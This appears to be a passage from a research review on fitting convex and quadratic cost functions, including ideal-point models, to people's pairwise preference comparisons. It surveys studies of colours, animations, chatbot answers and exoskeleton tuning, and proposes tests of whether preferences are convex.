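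The bound on the planner's gain applies to any learned function, including a quadratic. For rewards linear in their unknowns, Bakshi and Bose also calculate how many comparisons are enough to guarantee that some search will help. This result covers a quadratic cost, which is linear in $M$ and $b=Ma$, if the person's cost really is quadratic and the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to how much more the candidates vary than the options people compared.

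A convex cost makes failure easier to detect. Once a solver has certified a unique lowest point, more computing cannot change the choice, so a designer can show that option to the person who made the comparisons before using it. With a neural network, a longer search may keep finding new options that the network overrates. Checking the chosen option this way is less useful for a controller, which solves a new problem in every state.

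A stronger guarantee holds if the person's own preferences are convex. A search confined to mixtures of options the person likes then never returns anything worse than the worst of those options, however wrong the learned cost is. Because this guarantee comes from the person's preferences, it would hold equally well for a search that used a neural reward model.

None of these studies optimised both a convex cost and an unrestricted network fitted to the same comparisons. A direct test would fit both and an input-convex network, then plot the true cost of the selected option against the amount of search. It would need judges with convex and non-convex preferences, and some sets of comparisons that cover only one side of the ideal. If convex models avoid the problem, the true cost of the options they select should level off near the best possible value. If they only fail more predictably, it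 should level off at a higher value that stays similar when researchers refit the model to new answers.

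## Evidence from real respondents

Models that assume each person has an ideal point predict real people's choices well above chance. It is still unclear whether their preferences are convex, because researchers have not fitted both a general convex cost and an unrestricted cost to the same people's answers. Evidence from people is also scarcer than the number of methods suggests, since many papers on tuning machines to their users simulate the user's answers with a formula.

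### Twelve animated amoebas

Kingston and Egerstedt tested their method with an audience of 25 people and 12 motions of a computer-animated amoeba. For each question, the audience saw two of the motions next to motion-capture data of a person dancing the bhangra, a Punjabi folk dance, and chose which amoeba looked more like the dancer. Their answers produced 20 comparisons. The method represented each motion by every pixel of a blurred video.

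At least one ideal point was consistent with all 20 comparisons, which Kingston and Egerstedt counted in favour of their assumption. The region of possible ideal points was unbounded, so the result was only a direction. To look more like a bhangra dancer, an amoeba should above all move like amoeba 7 and unlike amoeba 2.

Both results follow from the number of pixels. Take any ranking of the 12 motions and give them costs $c_1,\dots,c_{12}$ in that order. A linear cost reproduces the ranking if

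$$v^\top x_i+k=c_i\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,12.$$

The unknowns in these 12 equations are $k$ and one entry of $v$ for every pixel of every frame. A solution exists unless one of the videos is an exact weighted combination of the others. An ideal point far enough away in the direction in which this cost falls gives the same ranking, and moving it further doesn't change that ranking. So for any answers without a cycle, some ideal point fits, and the region of ideal points that fit is unbounded.

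The fit shows that the 20 comparisons contained no cycle. This is some evidence that the answers were consistent, because 20 random answers about randomly chosen pairs would contain about 1.4 cycles of three motions on average. But an unrestricted neural network could fit the same comparisons equally well. The question also favoured the ideal point model, since it asked people to judge how closely motions resembled a target they could see.

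A fit would have been much stronger evidence with only a few features, because an ideal point with two equally weighted features can produce at most 1,992 of the 479,001,600 possible rankings of 12 options.

### Colour preferences

The colour data that Canal and colleagues analysed come much closer to a real test. The 48 respondents judged 37 colours, each described by its lightness and its position on a red–green and a blue–yellow scale. Each respondent saw every pair twice, once in each order, giving 1,332 answers per person. A quadratic cost on three features has nine unknowns per person and can produce fewer than $2\times10^{18}$ of the roughly $10^{43}$ possible rankings of 37 colours, so it could have fitted the answers poorly.

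Canal and colleagues trained on up to 300 answers per person, tested on the other 1,032, and repeated this for 30 random splits. Learning the weights gave markedly better predictions than fixing them all at 1. The designers of the colour scale, CIELAB, meant equal distances on it to look equally different, so people apparently care more about some visible differences than others. Lightness mattered most, as the researchers who collected the data also found. Because all three features use comparable units, the weight on lightness is easier to interpret than the weights from the admissions records.

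The experiment supports unequal weights but does not test convexity. Canal and colleagues required a positive semidefinite weight matrix in every model they fitted, so every fitted cost was convex. Refitting without that requirement would be an easy check. If predictions improved, and the new matrix made some departures from the "ideal" lower the cost, that would count against a convex quadratic. Both copies of each pair would first need to be on the same side of the train-test split, because about 23% of the test questions originally repeated a training pair in the opposite order, which could help a flexible model more than a quadratic one.

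### Summaries, images and chatbot answers

Chen and colleagues' method, PAL, uses an ideal point in a learned space. They tested it on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts and between computer-generated images. They trained only small networks on top of existing representations, while the competing models had about a billion parameters.

| Human choices | PAL | Larger neural model |
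|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 61.4% | 65.8% |
| Images, first test set | 71.1% | 71.9% |
| Images, second test set, without pairs seen in training | 70.0% | 68.0% |

PAL did slightly better on one image test and worse on summaries. In a separate summary test, it scored one to two points lower than a method that used a 6-billion-parameter model.

These accuracies say little about convexity, because PAL measures distance only after a neural network has transformed the options. Any cost $f$ with a lowest value $f_{\min}$ can take this form. The network can compute

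$$\phi(x)=\sqrt{f(x)-f_{\min}},$$

and with the ideal at 0, the squared distance is $f(x)-f_{\min}$. PAL's results therefore show that a small model can predict people's choices about as well as a much larger one on some tasks, but they do not show that the choices have a simple shape.

The same data gave PAL little chance to benefit from modelling differences between people. On summaries, its accuracy was 61.4% with either one prototype user or ten. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how researchers collected the labels. The summary labellers followed a strict rubric, and only those who agreed often enough with the researchers kept their jobs. In the image data, users agreed on 94.4% of the 12,487 training pairs that different people had labelled. Such rare disagreement cannot explain why the models were wrong on nearly 30% of the pairs.

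To add disagreement between users, Chen and colleagues applied colour filters to some of the images and assigned half the users a preference for blue and half a preference for red. PAL then predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model. These colour preferences were invented, so the result belongs with the simulations.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested PAL on 854 real users whose tastes were more likely to differ. Of these, 131 came from Chatbot Arena, where people ask questions and compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots, and 723 came from PRISM, an international dataset that focuses on values and controversial topics. The test was hard because it kept only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly.

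| Users | Size of starting model | PAL | One reward model for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 3 billion parameters | 60.6% | 69.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 8 billion | 56.7% | 68.3% |
| PRISM | 3 billion | 56.8% | 61.7% |
| PRISM | 8 billion | 54.2% | 64.3% |

The reward model that ignored individual differences scored highest every time, but it could learn from about 23,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, while the filtered set contained only 1,338, including those for testing. Two other personalised methods, which use neural networks without an ideal point, scored between 53.9% and 58.3% with the same starting models. PAL's range was similar, so the ideal point made no consistent difference.

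Individual taste remains hard to predict with any of these models. Leading reward models performed poorly on *Personalized RewardBench*, where both answers to a prompt are equally good in general but only one suits the particular user. Part of the problem is that each person supplies few comparisons; the median Chatbot Arena user in the test by Ryan and colleagues had supplied seven. It is also unclear from a choice whether the user liked an answer's content or its style.

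### Tuning machines for their users

The best-documented tuning study with people concerns a powered prosthetic leg. In *A Sample-Efficient Black-Box Optimizer to Train Policies*, Thatte, Duan and Geyer (2017) recruited seven healthy people, who wore the prosthesis with a modified knee brace on a treadmill. The controller had three adjustable parameters, the strengths of three virtual knee muscles. For each comparison, a participant walked for ten seconds with each of two combinations of strengths and chose the better one. Each participant made 50 comparisons with each of three methods for choosing which combinations to compare, then rated the resulting controllers six times on a scale from 1 to 5.

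| How the method chose the questions | Median rating | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| To learn as much as possible about the best settings | 4 | 4.0 |
| At random, spread over the range | 4 | 3.5 |
| To improve on the best settings so far | 3 | 3.1 |

All three strategies used a Gaussian process, so the ratings reflect differences in how questions were chosen, not in the shape of the cost function. The third strategy often asked about nearly identical settings, for which people's answers are least reliable. The differences are tentative because there were only seven people.

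Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, asked wearers of a lower-body exoskeleton to compare gaits and suggest improvements, and the method consistently found settings that the wearers preferred. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, extended the approach to more settings by searching along one line at a time, and found that the wearers' underlying reward functions differed. *POLAR* (2022) describes further experiments that mapped each wearer's preferences over a range of gaits. Such maps could show whether each wearer's cost has a single dip, although a smooth model fitted to few answers can create or hide a second dip.

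*Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) fits a Gaussian process to each user's own answers because a neural model would first require comparisons from many people.

For car passengers, the evidence comes from simulation. In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025) wanted to adjust a car's driving style using a passenger's comparisons. Tuning more than three settings took an impractical number of drives, so they started from a model of how people drive, which made the search faster in simulation. The driving data came from real people, but nobody compared styles while riding in the car, and drivers may want something different when they are passengers. In the earlier study by Zhu, Bemporad and Piga, Zhu served as the human calibrator.

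The mini-golf experiment by Bıyık and colleagues provides the clearest human evidence about the shape of the function. A Gaussian process beat a linear reward, but the experiment did not include a convex quadratic cost, which can rank a middle target highest when a linear reward cannot.

### Inconsistent answers, cut-offs and several favourites

People sometimes contradict themselves, and a few contradictions don't mean that their preferences are circular. Suppose someone ranks three options A, B and C in that order but answers each question wrongly with probability $e$. The three answers form a cycle with probability

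$$(1-e)^2e+e^2(1-e)=e(1-e).$$

With an error rate of 10%, a group of three colours has a 9% chance of containing a cycle even if the person has a consistent ranking in mind. The 37 colours form 7,770 such groups, so errors alone would produce about 700 cycles. Real circular preferences would produce more cycles than that. They would affect all the models equally, since each one scores options separately.

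Asking a person the same questions twice makes it possible to estimate their error rate. If they give the same answer both times for 90% of pairs, and errors are independent and equally likely for every pair, the error rate is about 5%. No model could then be expected to predict more than about 95% of that person's answers. The colour respondents saw each pair twice, so one could calculate this limit for each of them.

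A model could account for some causes of inconsistent answers. Thatte and colleagues suggest letting people answer "I don't know", which would indicate that two settings are about equally good. They also suggest adding time to the model, because people get used to a prosthesis and may come to prefer different settings.

A cut-off can make preferences non-convex even if the person never makes a mistake. For example, a buyer might reject any flat smaller than 50 square metres and otherwise look only at the price.

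| Flat | Size | Price | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 m² | €700,000 | 1 |
| B | 30 m² | €300,000 | 2 |
| C | 40 m² | €400,000 | 3 |

Only flat A meets the cut-off, and B is cheaper than C, so the buyer ranks C last. Convex preferences could not produce this ranking, because C lies on the line between A and B, a quarter of the way from B to A. If the buyer regarded all flats under 50 square metres as equally unacceptable, the preferences would be convex. A cut-off of this kind led to one of the two violations of convexity in the Paris study by Argyris and colleagues. The other five analysts showed no violations, but the questions were chosen to find the best flat, not to expose violations.

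Convex costs fail more seriously when a person has several separate favourites, because they must rate the options between two favourites at least as well as the worse favourite. The studies with people do not establish how common such preferences are. If pooled answers show two favourites, a researcher should also check whether the same people favour both.

### Averaging over people who disagree

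If every person's cost $f_i$ is convex, then the average $\bar f$ over $n$ people is convex too. Adding up everyone's convexity inequality and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\bar f(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)z)\le\lambda\bar f(x)+(1-\lambda)\bar f(z).$$

The average is therefore easy to minimise, but its lowest point may suit few people. Suppose half the drinkers want no sugar and half want four teaspoons. Their average cost is

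$$\tfrac12s^2+\tfrac12(s-4)^2=(s-2)^2+4,$$

which is lowest at two teaspoons. If people only finish a coffee that is within one teaspoon of their ideal, nobody finishes this one, whereas half would finish a black coffee.

Unequal weights move the minimum towards the amount preferred by the people with larger weights. If the first group's weight is 3 and the second group's is 1, the best amount on average is one teaspoon. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a larger weight also means fewer mistakes, so people who answer more consistently have more influence on the average, even if they don't care more about the outcome.

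A cost fitted to pooled answers generally differs from this average. If the two equal groups of drinkers compare zero, two and four teaspoons without mistakes, their answers split evenly on every pair, so the fitted cost is the same for all three coffees.

Pooled answers can contain a cycle even when everyone has a convex quadratic cost. This can happen, for example, when three drinkers compare black coffee, coffee with four teaspoons of sugar, and coffee with four centilitres of milk. The drinkers give sugar and milk equal weight but differ in their ideal combination of the two.

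| Ideal coffee | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Black | Sugar | Milk |
| (4, 3) | Sugar | Milk | Black |
| (1, 3) | Milk | Black | Sugar |

Two of the three drinkers prefer black coffee to coffee with sugar, two prefer coffee with sugar to coffee with milk, and two prefer coffee with milk to black coffee. No single cost function fits these majorities, but a separate ideal point for each drinker fits every answer. A test of convexity should therefore keep each person's answers separate where possible.

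### A test that convexity could fail

A good test needs more options than the model has parameters, and some options must lie between others. A quadratic cost over three features needs at least ten options to determine its parameters, so the 37 colours are plenty to reveal a poor fit, which the 12 amoeba motions could not do.

The simplest design varies the options along a line, for example by changing one setting of an exoskeleton. If a respondent's cost function is convex, the cost can't rise and then fall along that line, so an option can never be worse than options on both sides of it.

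| Options on the line | Possible rankings | Allowed by convex preferences | Allowed by a quadratic cost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 11 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 128 | 29 |
| 12 | 479,001,600 | 2,048 | 67 |

A random ranking of eight options would fit a convex cost only about 0.3% of the time. The same answers can distinguish a quadratic cost from other convex costs. Covering interactions between features would require several lines in different directions.

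Because people make mistakes, the researcher should repeat questions to estimate the error rate, then compare the observed violations of convexity with the number that errors alone would produce. If a person with convex preferences has an error rate of 10%, an option between two others will lose to both of them at most 9% of the time. With 200 independent trials, the standard error of this figure is about two percentage points, so a rate of 15% would be clear evidence against convexity. Errors are more common when options are almost equally good, so the repeated questions should use the same pairs as the test.

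Pooled answers allow a weaker test of convexity. Let $m$ be the option halfway between $x$ and $z$. A person with convex preferences cannot prefer both $x$ and $z$ to $m$. So if everyone has convex preferences and makes no mistakes, the share who choose $x$ over $m$ and the share who choose $z$ over $m$ add up to at most 100%. The same limit holds on average when people's costs are convex and their errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. For example, if half of people want no sugar and half want four teaspoons, the shares who choose each of these over two teaspoons add up to exactly 100%. The total would be 200% if everyone preferred both extremes to two teaspoons.

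To find out which model best predicts people's answers, a researcher would fit a quadratic cost, a general convex cost and an unrestricted function to the same data. The test should include options absent from the training data, since a flexible model can learn a separate score for each option in that data. People should also try the option each model selects, since predictive accuracy alone is a poor guide to how good that option is.

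The existing colour data would support most of this analysis. For each respondent, a linear program with 148 unknowns for the costs and slopes could find the convex cost that minimises the total size of the violations of their answers. The predictions from this cost could then be compared with those of a quadratic cost and a Gaussian process. Testing the selected colours would require new answers from people.
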